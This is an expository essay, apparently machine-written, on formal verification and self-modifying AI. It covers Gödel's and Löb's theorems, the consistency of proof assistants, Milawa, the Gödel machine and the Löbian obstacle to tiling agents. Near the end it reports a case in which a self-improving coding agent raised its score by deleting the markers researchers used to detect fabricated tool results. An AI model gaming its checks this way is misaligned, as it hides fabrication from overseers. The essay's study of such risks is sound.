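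Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to ACL2, Isabelle/HOL, HOL Light, Rocq and Lean. Each can prove its own consistency, meaning that none of its valid proofs ends in a contradiction, only if it is inconsistent. Such a proof would be useless anyway because, as Harrison points out in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), an inconsistent logic can prove anything, including its own consistency.

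But a prover can still prove that a checker's code follows the rules of the logic, since that is a claim about the code. A stronger theory can also prove a weaker one consistent, though people then have to trust the stronger theory. (Löb's theorem, a related result, limits what a program can prove about a successor with the same axioms.)

### "This program never does X"

For many claims about programs, the axioms only need to be consistent. Suppose a theory containing basic arithmetic proves that a program never divides by zero. If the claim were false, the program would divide by zero on some input, say at step 5,012.

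Suppose a theory that includes basic arithmetic proves that a program never divides by zero, but the program does divide by zero at step 5,012 on some input. The run up to that step is a finite calculation, and basic arithmetic can prove the result of any finite calculation, just as it can prove that 2 + 2 = 4. The theory would therefore also prove that the program divides by zero, which is a contradiction. So if the theory is consistent, the program never divides by zero.

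This argument doesn't require the axioms to be true. Someone who thinks infinite sets don't exist can still accept a "never" claim proved from axioms about them, as long as those axioms are consistent.

The K5 division theorem has this form, because a finite calculation would reveal a wrongly rounded quotient. So does the claim that a proof checker never accepts a text that breaks the rules.

### "This program always halts"

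A claim that a program halts is different. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for addition, multiplication and induction on the natural numbers. The following program looks for a contradiction in it:

```
search:
  go through all possible texts, shortest first
  stop on finding a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic
```

Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it is, `search` runs forever. We can add "`search` halts" to Peano arithmetic as an axiom.

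The program `search` looks for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds one. Adding the axiom that `search` halts gives a larger theory that is still consistent. If the axiom led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic would prove that `search` never halts and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The larger theory is therefore consistent but proves a false claim, that `search` halts. It also proves its own inconsistency, because any proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic is also a proof in the larger theory.

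The argument about division by zero doesn't work here because a run that never ends is not a finite calculation. The enlarged theory can prove that `search` is still running after a billion steps, or after any other number. None of these facts contradicts the claim that it will stop later.

To trust a proof that a program halts, one therefore also needs the axioms to be Σ₁-sound, which means that if they prove that a program halts, it does. Σ₁-soundness is weaker than full soundness, but consistency doesn't guarantee it.

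Including a time limit in the claim being proved avoids this requirement. "This program sorts n elements in at most n² steps" means that the program is never still running after n² steps, so it is enough for the axioms to be consistent. A time limit is also more useful than a mere guarantee of halting for a braking system or an operating-system kernel, because a program that halts too late is as useless there as one that never halts.

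Bresolin and Mamino's example is the twin prime conjecture. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the conjecture is that there is always a larger pair, so a program that starts at any number and searches upward for twin primes always halts. If someone proved the conjecture in Lean, the consistency of Lean's logic would not be enough to show that the conjecture was true.

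Bresolin and Mamino close this gap by comparing Lean with ZFC plus axioms for inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach them. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that any exist. Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, including claims that a program halts. Anyone who believes the set-theoretic axioms are true should therefore believe what Lean proves about halting.

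### How strong the logics are

Logicians often compare theories by asking which can prove the other consistent. On this measure the provers differ enormously.

| Prover | Approximate strength |
|---|---|
| ACL2 | Slightly more than Peano arithmetic |
| HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL | Far more than Peano arithmetic, but less than ZFC |
| Rocq with an added axiom of choice | The same as Lean |
| Lean | ZFC plus, for every number n, an axiom that n inaccessible cardinals exist |

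ACL2 allows induction along an ordering called ε₀, which is much longer than the ordering of the natural numbers. Gentzen used induction along ε₀ in 1936 to prove Peano arithmetic consistent.

Higher-order logic has a type of natural numbers, a type of sets of numbers, a type of sets of those sets, and so on. To prove the logic consistent, one needs a single collection large enough to contain all these types. Higher-order logic can't prove that such a collection exists, but ordinary set theory can.

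In earlier work, Mario Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean, established the upper limit for Lean by building a model of its logic in set theory. The model needs the inaccessible cardinals because each of Lean's universes, which are types whose members are types, must be very large.

Much of this strength remains without the axiom of choice. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, proves that ZF (ZFC without choice) is consistent, assuming only excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Many people expected Lean's logic to be much weaker than ZF under this assumption. The difficulty is that in Lean, a proof that each x has exactly one matching y does not provide a function that computes y. Carneiro found a form of recursion that gets around this well enough for the consistency proof, and he checked the argument in about 2,000 lines of Lean.

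Lean lists no axioms for Carneiro's theorem because the theorem takes excluded middle as a hypothesis. Lean's axiom list therefore doesn't show how strong a logic a proof needs. The built-in rules for types and universes already provide a great deal of logical strength.

### How much strength program proofs use

Most program proofs use very little of their axioms' strength. The seL4 proof needed no more than higher-order logic, and the K5 and Athlon proofs used ACL2, which has a weaker logic. Such proofs mainly involve induction on numbers, lists and trees, or on the length of a run.

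Proofs that a program halts sometimes need stronger axioms, because the program may take an extremely long time. One such program starts by writing a number in terms of 2, so that 4 is 2². It changes every 2 to a 3, which gives 3³ = 27, and subtracts 1. Then it writes 26 in terms of 3, changes every 3 to a 4, subtracts 1 again, and so on. The first values are 4, 26, 41, 60 and 83. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from any starting number, but from 4 the number of steps has more than 121 million digits. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic can't prove Goodstein's theorem, though the induction in ACL2 is just strong enough to prove it.

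Few useful programs behave like this. The stronger logics are mainly a convenience for program proofs, since they let people state general lemmas and can make a proof much shorter, as in Boolos's example.

If someone found a contradiction in the axioms about inaccessible cardinals, the theorem about `larger` would still be true. Its proof uses only a small part of Lean's logic, and people could repeat it in a weaker prover. It would be harder to find out how much of the logic a large Lean proof needs. A contributor to the Lean Zulip chat archive notes that one could count the universes a proof uses, but that this would give an upper bound far above what the argument requires.

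### Logics that proved inconsistent

Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC in about a century of use, but some newer logics have turned out to be inconsistent. In 1971 the logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types, which was therefore a member of itself. Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction from it.

His argument adapts an old paradox about well-orderings, which are orderings with no endless descending sequence. If one could collect all well-orderings and arrange them by length, the result would be a well-ordering longer than every member of the collection. But because it is a well-ordering, it would also belong to the collection, and so be longer than itself.

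Martin-Löf dropped the type of all types. Rocq and Lean instead have a sequence of universes, each of which belongs to the next and not to itself.

Definitions can cause contradictions too. They seem harmless because they only introduce abbreviations, but to a prover each definition is a new axiom. Harrison mentions that early versions of HOL, the prover from which HOL Light descends, accepted definitions that depended on a type not mentioned in the constant being defined. For example:

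```
c = "any two members of type A are equal"
```

Here A can be any type, but c has to be a single truth value. If A has one member, c is true, and if A is the type of numbers, c is false.

A subtler case affected Isabelle/HOL, which lets users declare a constant and define it later. A user could declare a truth value c, use it to define a type T, and then use T to define c:

```
T = the type whose members are True and c
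c = "T has more than one member"
```

Suppose the type T has the members True and c, and the constant c is defined as true exactly when T has more than one member. If c is true, then True is the only member of T, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. Isabelle rejected constants defined in terms of each other, but its check missed circular definitions that involved a type.

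Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published a repair in 2015. They proved that definitions are consistent with the rest of the logic if they contain no circles of either kind, and Isabelle now checks for both. Other researchers have since used HOL4, a related prover, to check a consistency proof for this kind of definition. The seL4 proof predates the repair but also passes in later versions of Isabelle, so it doesn't depend on such a circle.

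### Proofs about HOL Light

Several groups have proved that a checker follows its logic, that the logic is consistent, or both. A proof that the checker's full logic is consistent has to assume something the logic can't prove.

Harrison worked inside HOL Light itself. He wrote a formal description of the prover's 400-line kernel, leaving out its rules for definitions. Since Gödel's theorem prevented him from proving the logic consistent there, he proved two nearby results:

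- The logic is consistent if one assumes an extra axiom.
- Without that axiom, the logic is consistent if one removes its axiom of infinity, which provides a type with infinitely many members.

The extra axiom is that some collection C is larger than the natural numbers, and that whenever a collection is smaller than C, the collection of its subsets is also smaller than C. This makes C large enough to contain all the levels of higher-order logic. The axiom is provable in ordinary set theory. The second result doesn't require an extra axiom because without the axiom of infinity, every type can be finite, and the whole hierarchy fits inside the natural numbers.

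The second result covers a weaker logic, but Harrison considers it real reassurance because almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers involved renaming variables and led to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity.

A bug in HOL Light could have let through a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thinks it unlikely that this proof happened to trigger a bug nobody had met elsewhere, and he notes that HOL Light can export its proofs for Isabelle/HOL to check. A more serious limitation is that he translated the code into logic by hand and left out some details, such as shortcuts that compare memory addresses.

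*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, also covers definitions and a kernel written in CakeML, a version of ML with a verified compiler. Its proof, written in HOL4, assumes a large enough universe of sets. Candle, from 2022, extends this work to a complete prover modelled on HOL Light. A theorem about Candle's machine code covers every theorem the program can output, given the same assumption about sets and a model of the processor. In 2023 Candle's developers added a verified way to do fast calculations inside proofs.

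Reasoning from "higher-order logic proves this statement" to the statement itself requires a larger assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) did this with an assumption meant to match the existence of an inaccessible cardinal.

### Proofs about Rocq and Lean

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, describes Rocq's logic in Rocq and includes a checker that its developers proved correct. The proof assumes that calculations with well-typed expressions always end. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so Rocq can't prove it unless Rocq is inconsistent. The project has exposed a bug in Rocq.

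The 2024 version of *Lean4Lean* says that MetaRocq's proof also assumed, as an axiom, that the guard checker works. The guard checker rejects recursive functions that might not stop. Both of the recent Rocq bugs described earlier were in the guard checker, so a proof that assumes it works could not have revealed them.

The proof about lean4lean is less complete. By the 2026 version of *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro had verified the checker's four central functions. One of them decides whether two expressions are equal, and he proved that it never reports unequal expressions as equal. He had not proved that it always halts, and some comparisons in Lean's logic go on forever. The checker stops after a fixed number of nested calls, which can't make it accept a false proof.

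A failed proof attempt also led Carneiro to a bug in Lean's official kernel. Lean stored some information about each expression in a field with a limited number of bits. An expression nested about 17 million levels deep could overflow the field, and Lean would then treat it as having no variables. This made it possible to prove that two different universes were equal. Since the first belonged to the second, it would then belong to itself, as in Martin-Löf's theory. Lean's developers have fixed the bug.

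Carneiro had not yet verified the step that adds a new definition or theorem to those already accepted, or the handling of data types such as lists, the area where the bug behind the false Collatz disproof occurred. In tests on Lean's public site, lean4lean rejected all 97 faulty proofs but failed to accept 7 of the 150 valid ones.

The consistency of Lean's logic still depends on a proof on paper. *Lean4Lean: Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026) confirms that nobody had formalised this proof by January 2026. Carneiro wrote it for Lean 3, and it doesn't directly cover some features that Lean 4 added. He later found a mistake in one of its lemmas. The consistency result still holds because he had another way to prove it, but he now lists some results that depended on the lemma as conjectures, including that an expression can't have two different types. The verification of lean4lean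 needs these conjectures in some form.

Carneiro's proof also uses an assumption that he calls unsound. For each expression, Lean stores a 20-bit number that describes its variables. The proof assumes that this number is always correct, but for some expressions the correct number is too large for 20 bits. The assumption therefore contradicts the 20-bit limit, and in principle one could use the contradiction to prove anything about the checker. In practice, Lean crashes before it can build such an expression. The proof is still good evidence about the checker, because Carneiro used the assumption only to reason about expressions that Lean can build.

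## Programs that prove changes to their own code

Nearly all the proofs described so far are about programs that stay the same while they run. Researchers have also produced a few proofs about programs that change, the kind Yudkowsky's proposal requires.

### Code that changes while it runs

A processor reads its instructions from memory, and a program can write to the same memory. This one overwrites its own second instruction:

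```
100:  write "add 5" at address 101
101:  add 1
102:  stop
```

Suppose a program changes its own instruction at address 101 from "add 1" to "add 5" before the processor reaches it. The program then adds 5 to a counter, though someone who read it as fixed text would conclude that it adds 1. Most methods for proving programs correct assume that the code never changes, so they can't handle even this program.

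Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg removed that assumption in "Certified Self-Modifying Code" (2007) by treating instructions as ordinary data. A lemma about code then has to specify what the memory contains. For the program above, the lemma would be that if addresses 100 and 102 hold the instructions shown and the counter is x, the program stops with the counter at x + 5, whatever address 101 held at the start. To keep such lemmas manageable, they used separation logic, in which a lemma about one region of memory remains valid when a program changes another. They proved in Rocq that their rules are sound. Their examples include a boot loader, which copies an operating system into memory and jumps to it.

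In examples like these, the person writing the proof knows what code the program will write. A just-in-time compiler is harder because it translates another program into machine code while that program runs, so the code it writes depends on its input. Magnus Myreen's "Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86" (2010) describes a small one that he verified in HOL4. His theorem covers every input program in a simple language. One version of the compiler translates the whole program first, while the other alternates between writing code and running it, translating each part only when it is needed. Myreen's model also includes the processor's instruction cache, which may still hold an old copy of an instruction after the program overwrites it.

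The compiler itself never changes, though. Yudkowsky's AI would have to accept rewrites that nobody had thought of when people proved its first version correct.

### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

Jared Davis built a prover that does accept such rewrites, for his 2009 doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin. Milawa uses a logic much like ACL2's and starts with a simple proof checker that knows only the basic rules of inference. A user can write a new checker and submit it with a proof of this claim:

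> If the new checker accepts a proof of P, then P has a proof that the original checker would accept.

If the current checker accepts the proof of this claim, Milawa installs the new checker in its place.

Milawa has no basic rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A". It does have the axiom "not A, or A" and a rule that derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". Taking C to be A gives "B or A". Once someone has proved that this always works, a new checker can accept the swap as one step, without the full derivation.

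Davis went through 11 levels this way. The second adds derived rules for "and", "or" and "not". Later levels add case splitting and rewriting with equations, and the last accepts induction and other ACL2-style tactics as single steps. The proofs of the higher levels would have been far too long for the first checker, but each level makes the proof of the next feasible. Each new checker is compared with the original one, so mistakes do not build up from level to level. Anything the eleventh checker accepts has a proof from the basic rules, even though nobody constructs it.

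In "The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound" (2014), Davis and Myreen use HOL4 to show that every statement provable in Milawa's logic is true and that Milawa's kernel, about 2,000 lines of Lisp, follows that logic. The kernel proof needs the invariant that whichever checker is currently installed accepts only statements provable in the original system, so it also covers checkers that nobody has written yet.

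They combined these results with an earlier proof about the Lisp system that runs Milawa. That system is 7,500 lines of machine code and includes a just-in-time compiler, so it too writes code as it runs. It is fast enough to process the 4 gigabytes of proofs that take Milawa through its levels. The final theorem is that when Milawa runs on this system, it prints only true theorems. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's. The result assumes that HOL4's kernel, the processor model and the hardware are correct.

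Milawa is the closest existing example of what Yudkowsky proposed, since it replaces the part of itself that determines which replacements are allowed. But its specification is narrow and never changes. Each new checker accepts shorter proofs than the last, though the first checker could, given enough time, verify every theorem that the later ones can.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from the 2003 paper that Yudkowsky cites, is much more ambitious. It is a design for a general problem solver that earns rewards from its environment. Part of the machine works on its current task while another part searches for proofs. The axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the machine's own starting code. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that

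```
expected reward if it makes this rewrite now
  > expected reward if it keeps its code and goes on searching
```

Both sides of the comparison count all the reward the machine will receive for the rest of its life. The second side includes the rewrites the machine might find later, so the proof also has to show that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls a rewrite proved in this way globally optimal, but it is optimal only if the axioms describe the world correctly, and only for the reward the builders chose.

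A Gödel machine would ignore any change to its code that it couldn't prove was an improvement. This might exclude nearly all improvements. Milawa has to prove that one checker accepts only what another could accept in principle, which is a question about two short programs. But to approve even a minor speed-up, a Gödel machine has to prove something about its whole future in an environment that people can describe only roughly.

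### Risk over many rewrites

The argument for requiring proofs is that small risks add up over many rewrites. If an AI rewrites itself 500 times, with an independent 1% risk of ruining itself each time, it has a 99.3% chance of failing at some point. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post introducing a draft paper on the subject, Yudkowsky asked for a design whose rewrites carry no significant independent risk. In the discussion below the post, he spoke of a billion successive rewrites. Keeping the total risk to 1% over that many would require an average risk of about one in 100 billion per rewrite.

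Proofs could achieve this for the same reason that a long proof can be about as reliable as a short one. If all 500 rewrites rely on the same axioms and kernel, and this shared base has a 1% chance of containing an error, the total risk is still about 1%.

Proving each rewrite correct removes the risk of faulty reasoning at that step, but other risks accumulate if new rewrites need new assumptions. If each of 500 rewrites relied on a separate assumption with a 0.1% chance of being false, such as a model of a new processor, the chance that at least one was false would be 39%. An AI that searches for 500 acceptable proofs also has 500 opportunities to run into a bug in the proof checker's kernel.

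Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who took part in the 2013 discussion, replied that the risk at each rewrite doesn't have to be negligible from the start. If the risks are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, they add up to less than 2% however long the sequence continues. Another participant asked why independent risks would fall like this. Independent risks can differ in size, but something has to make the later rewrites safer. Sinick's example was China's economy, which stagnated for a long time before its growth became more reliable. The analogy may not hold for an AI, which might get better at checking its work but might also attempt more drastic changes.

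Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, suggested a more general condition in the same discussion, and Benja Fallenstein spelled it out. Let X be a measure of the AI's quality between 0 and 1, where 0 means catastrophe and X stays at 0 once it gets there. The condition is that the expected value of X after each rewrite is at least its value before. If X starts at 0.99, its expected value then never falls below 0.99. Since X can't exceed 1, the probability that it is above 0 is at least its expected value, so the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is at most 1%.

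Fallenstein objected that this mostly restates the problem, and a calculation supports him. Suppose X starts at 0.5 and each rewrite has a 1% risk of catastrophe. To keep the expected value from falling, X has to grow by about 1% each time the AI survives, and after 68 rewrites it can't do so again without exceeding 1. The condition can hold forever only if the risks fall, as they do in Sinick's reply. Steinhardt thought the restatement was still useful because it suggests a design rule of accepting a risk only when it brings information that will reduce later risks.

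In some cases, tests can keep lowering the risk of accepting a bad rewrite. Suppose each test gives a score between 0 and 1, and a rewrite must show an average score above some threshold. For n independent tests, the chance that the average overstates the true value by 0.05 or more is at most e^(−0.005n). About 920 tests bring this down to 1%. To keep the total risk to 1% over 500 rewrites, each rewrite can have a risk of one in 50,000, which takes about 2,160 tests per rewrite. Little more than twice the testing therefore makes the risk at each rewrite 500 times smaller. *SGM* (2025) describes a "statistical Gödel machine" that replaces proofs with statistical tests and divides a fixed allowance for error among the rewrites.

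Yudkowsky argued that the statistical approach doesn't suit rewrites that could cause a catastrophe, for example by changing how the AI represents its goals. Rare failures barely affect an average score. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses would take about 4.6 million tests without a failure. He also argued that tests support a guarantee only if future cases resemble the tested ones, and that otherwise "every context shift breaks the guarantee". Someone pointed out that not all statistical methods assume one fixed distribution of cases. But they all assume something about how future cases relate to past ones, and an AI that has just become more capable will encounter situations that its tests didn't include.

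### Löb's theorem

Proofs face an obstacle of their own when an AI uses them to approve a successor that also relies on proofs. It comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be any theory of the kind Gödel's second theorem covers. For any statement P:

> If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Anyone who believes T's axioms also believes the inner statement, "if T proves P, then P", for every P. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only when it already proves P, and then the assurance is no longer needed.

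The proof takes four steps. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".

1. Add "not P" to T as an axiom. The larger theory proves that T doesn't prove P, because otherwise P would be true.
2. T fails to prove P exactly when adding "not P" leads to no contradiction. So the larger theory proves that it is itself consistent.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, the larger theory must therefore be inconsistent.
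4. Since adding "not P" leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

### Why an AI can't simply approve its equal

Imagine an AI that takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to replace itself with a successor that finds proofs faster but follows the same rule. The natural argument for doing so is short:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
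2. Therefore, any action it takes will be safe.

T can prove the first line because it is a fact about the successor's code. To derive the second line from the first, the AI needs T to prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. For an unsafe action, the AI can't rule out that T proves it safe, because ruling that out would prove T consistent.

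The AI can't prove every possible action safe or impossible in advance, because a better successor is meant to find actions its predecessor didn't think of. If the AI stays in place to check each of the successor's proofs, it hasn't replaced itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 draft, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". An agent "tiles" if it would approve a successor much like itself, which would approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

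A Gödel machine faces the same obstacle. To compare two possible futures, it has to estimate how well its later rewrites will turn out, and it can't in general assume that whatever it proves later will be true.

The AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with an extra axiom, "if T₀ proves P, then P", for every statement P. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An AI that uses T₅₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₄₉₉, because T₅₀₀ includes the axiom "if T₄₉₉ proves P, then P" for every P. That successor can approve one that uses T₄₉₈. After 500 rewrites the AI uses T₀ and can't approve another rewrite in this way.

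Its builders could start with a higher-numbered theory, which would allow more rewrites but still only finitely many. They could also start above all the numbered theories, with one that contains the axioms of every Tₙ. An AI using that theory could choose any n for its successor, so nobody would have to fix the number of rewrites in advance, but that choice would limit how many rewrites could follow. The number of rewrites stays finite however far the builders extend the list with infinite ordinals, because a well-ordering has no endless descending sequence.

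### Why Milawa doesn't have this problem

Milawa replaces its checker without weakening its axioms because it only has to prove that if the new checker accepts a proof of P, the original system proves P. It doesn't have to prove that P is true. Someone who believes the axioms can infer P from "the original system proves P". Davis and Myreen made this inference for all P at once in HOL4, whose stronger logic allows it.

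Builders could give an AI the same design. They would require it to act only if T proves that the action is safe, and let it replace any of its code once it had proved that the new code obeys the same rule. The rule would still hold after any number of rewrites, and people who believe T's axioms could conclude that every action was safe.

This seems to be a real way around the obstacle, but it has two drawbacks. The AI could never adopt a stronger theory, however good its reasons. It would also follow the rule because its builders had fixed it, not because it had worked out that doing so leads to good results. One participant in the 2013 discussion hoped that advanced agents would use their rules of thumb because they believed the rules worked, "not because they are built into your nature". The Löbian obstacle is a problem for agents of that kind. An AI that judges rewrites by their results,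 as a Gödel machine does, would find no proof that replacing itself under this rule was safe.

### Partial answers in logic

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft describes ways for such an agent to approve successors indefinitely. One of them, parametric polymorphism, uses a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified natural number. The theory, which we can call Tκ, has the axioms of T and also this one for every statement P(κ):

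```
if κ > 0 and Tκ proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1)
```

Suppose an AI acts only after proving in Tκ that the world will be safe for the next κ steps, and it is deciding whether to build a successor with the same theory and rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, building the successor takes one step, which the AI can show to be safe. The successor will act only if Tκ proves that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps. By the new axiom, such a proof implies that the world will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the building step, which makes κ in total. The AI can therefore approve a successor that is no weaker than itself, and the successor can do the same. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because the axiom's conclusion is about κ − 1 instead of κ.

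People who believe T can also check by induction that the new axioms are true. When κ is 0, the axioms don't apply. If they are true when κ is n, then anything Tκ proves holds for n, which makes the axioms true when κ is n + 1. They are therefore true for every number, and the world stays safe for any number of steps. This reasoning takes place outside Tκ, which can't prove its own axioms true.

Another approach uses a sequence of theories that never ends. In a 2013 report, Fallenstein described a sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. The list above ends because it counts down to T₀, but this sequence counts up. Each of the theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on contains Peano arithmetic. Sₙ also has the axiom "Sₙ₊₁ is consistent", unless one of the first n possible texts is a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, this exception never applies and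 the sequence never ends. None of the theories can prove that it never ends, which lets them avoid a contradiction.

An AI could use S₀ and approve a successor that uses S₁, which could approve one that uses S₂, and so on forever. If a theory is consistent, its proofs that something never happens can be trusted, as long as a finite calculation would reveal any violation. But it is odd for an AI's confidence in its successor to depend on an unrelated question about set theory. The construction shows that the obstacle isn't absolute, but it explains little about why one agent should rely on another.

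Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that removing the obstacle carelessly is dangerous. Their example, from a note by Yudkowsky, is an AI whose goal is to press a button at some point. Suppose the AI could assume that whatever its successor proves is true. The AI would reason that its successor will act only after proving that someone will eventually press the button, so it can safely leave the job to the successor. Each successor would reason the same way, so no version would ever press the button, even though each had proved that someone would.

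This is the procrastination paradox. A deadline prevents it, since the last version before the deadline has to press the button itself. Claims that the world stays safe for a given number of steps also avoid it, because one finite run can violate them. The paradox matters most for open-ended goals. Saying that such a goal will be met is the same kind of claim as saying that a program halts, which consistent axioms were not enough to show.

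Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented one of these ideas in software. Their 2015 paper, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", derives P from "HOL proves P" by adding a large-cardinal assumption. This assumption lets them build, inside HOL4, a collection of sets in which all of HOL's axioms are true. Whatever HOL proves is then true in that collection, and their software constructs a proof that P means the same thing inside the collection as outside it.

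That covers one step down, from HOL with the extra assumption to HOL without it. Fallenstein and Kumar use an infinite series of such assumptions to extend the method to model polymorphism, a relative of the technique with κ that they intended for verifying systems that can replace themselves. So a prover can carry out this kind of reasoning, and a kernel can check it. But Fallenstein and Kumar did not apply it to an AI that rewrote itself, and the added assumptions are stronger than most program proofs need.

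### Probabilities instead of proofs

All these methods prove their conclusions with certainty, whereas an AI in the real world would have to act on probabilities. Yudkowsky's post acknowledges this as a serious gap. Adding an axiom to a theory never invalidates a proof, but adding evidence can make a probable conclusion improbable. So even if a successor's actions will probably be good, the agent that approves it can't assume this will remain probable once the successor learns more.

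In "Definability of 'Truth' in Probabilistic Logic" (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried to weaken the underlying logical limits by finding a way to assign a probability to every statement, including statements about those same probabilities. They required that if the probability of P lies strictly between a and b, the system assign probability 1 to "the probability of P lies between a and b". The system can therefore assign probability 1 to arbitrarily precise estimates of its own probabilities, but never to their exact values.

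This small uncertainty is enough to avoid the usual paradoxes. Let G be the statement "the probability of G is less than 0.5". If G's probability were 0.4, the system would assign probability 1 to the claim that it is less than 0.5. That claim is G, so G's probability would be 1, not 0.4. If G's probability were 0.6, G would be false and the system would assign it probability 0. The only remaining value is exactly 0.5, and the system can't distinguish this from a value very slightly less.

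Christiano and colleagues proved that such an assignment exists, but their proof doesn't show how to compute one. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), also lists two reports on limits. Fallenstein's "Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic" (2014) considers the button problem in this setting. Will Sawin and Abram Demski's 2013 report is about methods that a computer can carry out. If such a method gives every true claim of the form "this program never halts" a probability that approaches 1, it will give some true claims of the form "this program halts on every input" a low probability.

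"Logical Induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a computable method, though one far too slow to use, that gradually improves the probabilities it assigns to mathematical statements. They proved that the method comes to rely on its own future probabilities. For example, the probability it assigns now to a statement P, conditional on it later assigning P a probability above 90%, is about 90% or more. Under Löb's theorem, a system that relies on proofs can't have this kind of confidence in its later self. But the result applies only to beliefs, and an AI that approves a successor also has to judge what the successor will do.

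### Do real agents need any of this?

In the 2013 discussion, Steinhardt argued that an AI probably doesn't need to prove its rewrites safe and probably couldn't do so. He pointed out that any system that learns is constantly modifying itself without proofs. He expected practical methods for handling probabilities to avoid most of these problems with self-reference. Sinick objected instead that there were so many possible AI designs that work on one was unlikely to apply to whatever people eventually built.

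Yudkowsky agreed that his model was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He argued that someone who can't describe how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is confused about the game, even though knowing this isn't enough to build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Fallenstein and Soares took a similar position in "Vingean Reflection" (2015). They doubted that real agents would act entirely on formal proofs, but considered proof the best available model of how an agent could reason about a more intelligent successor.

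Some agents now edit their own code without using proofs, as Steinhardt predicted. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave an agent basic programming tools and let it edit the code that directs its language model. The agent used benchmark results to decide which changes to keep. Its success rate on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 17% to 53%.

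Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named their *Darwin Gödel Machine* after Schmidhuber's design but dropped its central requirement, a proof that each change is beneficial, because they consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes. Their system keeps an archive of agents, lets them produce modified versions of themselves and tests the results. Schmidhuber co-authored a successor, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026). Earlier systems favour agents with high benchmark scores, on the assumption that these will also produce the best descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that this assumption is often wrong, so they rate an agent by how well its descendants perform. This is closer to how a Gödel machine judges a rewrite, by its later consequences, but the system estimates those consequences from samples instead of proving them.

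These systems show that self-modification can improve performance without proofs. They are weaker evidence about safety, because they went through far fewer rewrites than Yudkowsky had in mind, and researchers ran them in isolation and could discard a bad version. Zhang and colleagues also report a failure of the kind Yudkowsky warned about, which benchmarks can't prevent if an agent can change how they measure its goal. They rewarded agents for no longer making up results from tools the agents hadn't run. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the researchers' code used to detect made-up results.

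Recent theoretical work still studies tiling but mostly no longer requires proof. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that designers must give an AI the right safeguards and also ensure that it has no motive to remove them, whether by rewriting itself or by manipulating people. He studies agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value, particularly updateless agents, which choose a plan for all possible observations in advance and don't revise it after observing something.

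A standard puzzle shows why an agent might want to rewrite itself. Someone who can predict the agent's behaviour tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he pays the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid after tails. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $4,950 on average. After seeing tails, an ordinary agent has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. It would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay. An updateless agent already follows the plan that looked best beforehand, so it has no such reason to change.

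*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* cites a 2025 theorem that makes this precise. Under the theorem's assumptions, one kind of updateless agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unchanged. The article tries to remove the assumption of omniscience, because a real agent would have to estimate the values of its options and could get them wrong. The theorem also doesn't rule out self-modification, since the agent might be indifferent between modifying itself and staying unchanged.

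## What can be proved about today's AI systems

Theories of tiling describe abstract agents, whereas today's most capable AI systems rely on neural networks. People can prove far less about a trained network than about a divider or a compiler.

### Why correct code doesn't guarantee good behaviour

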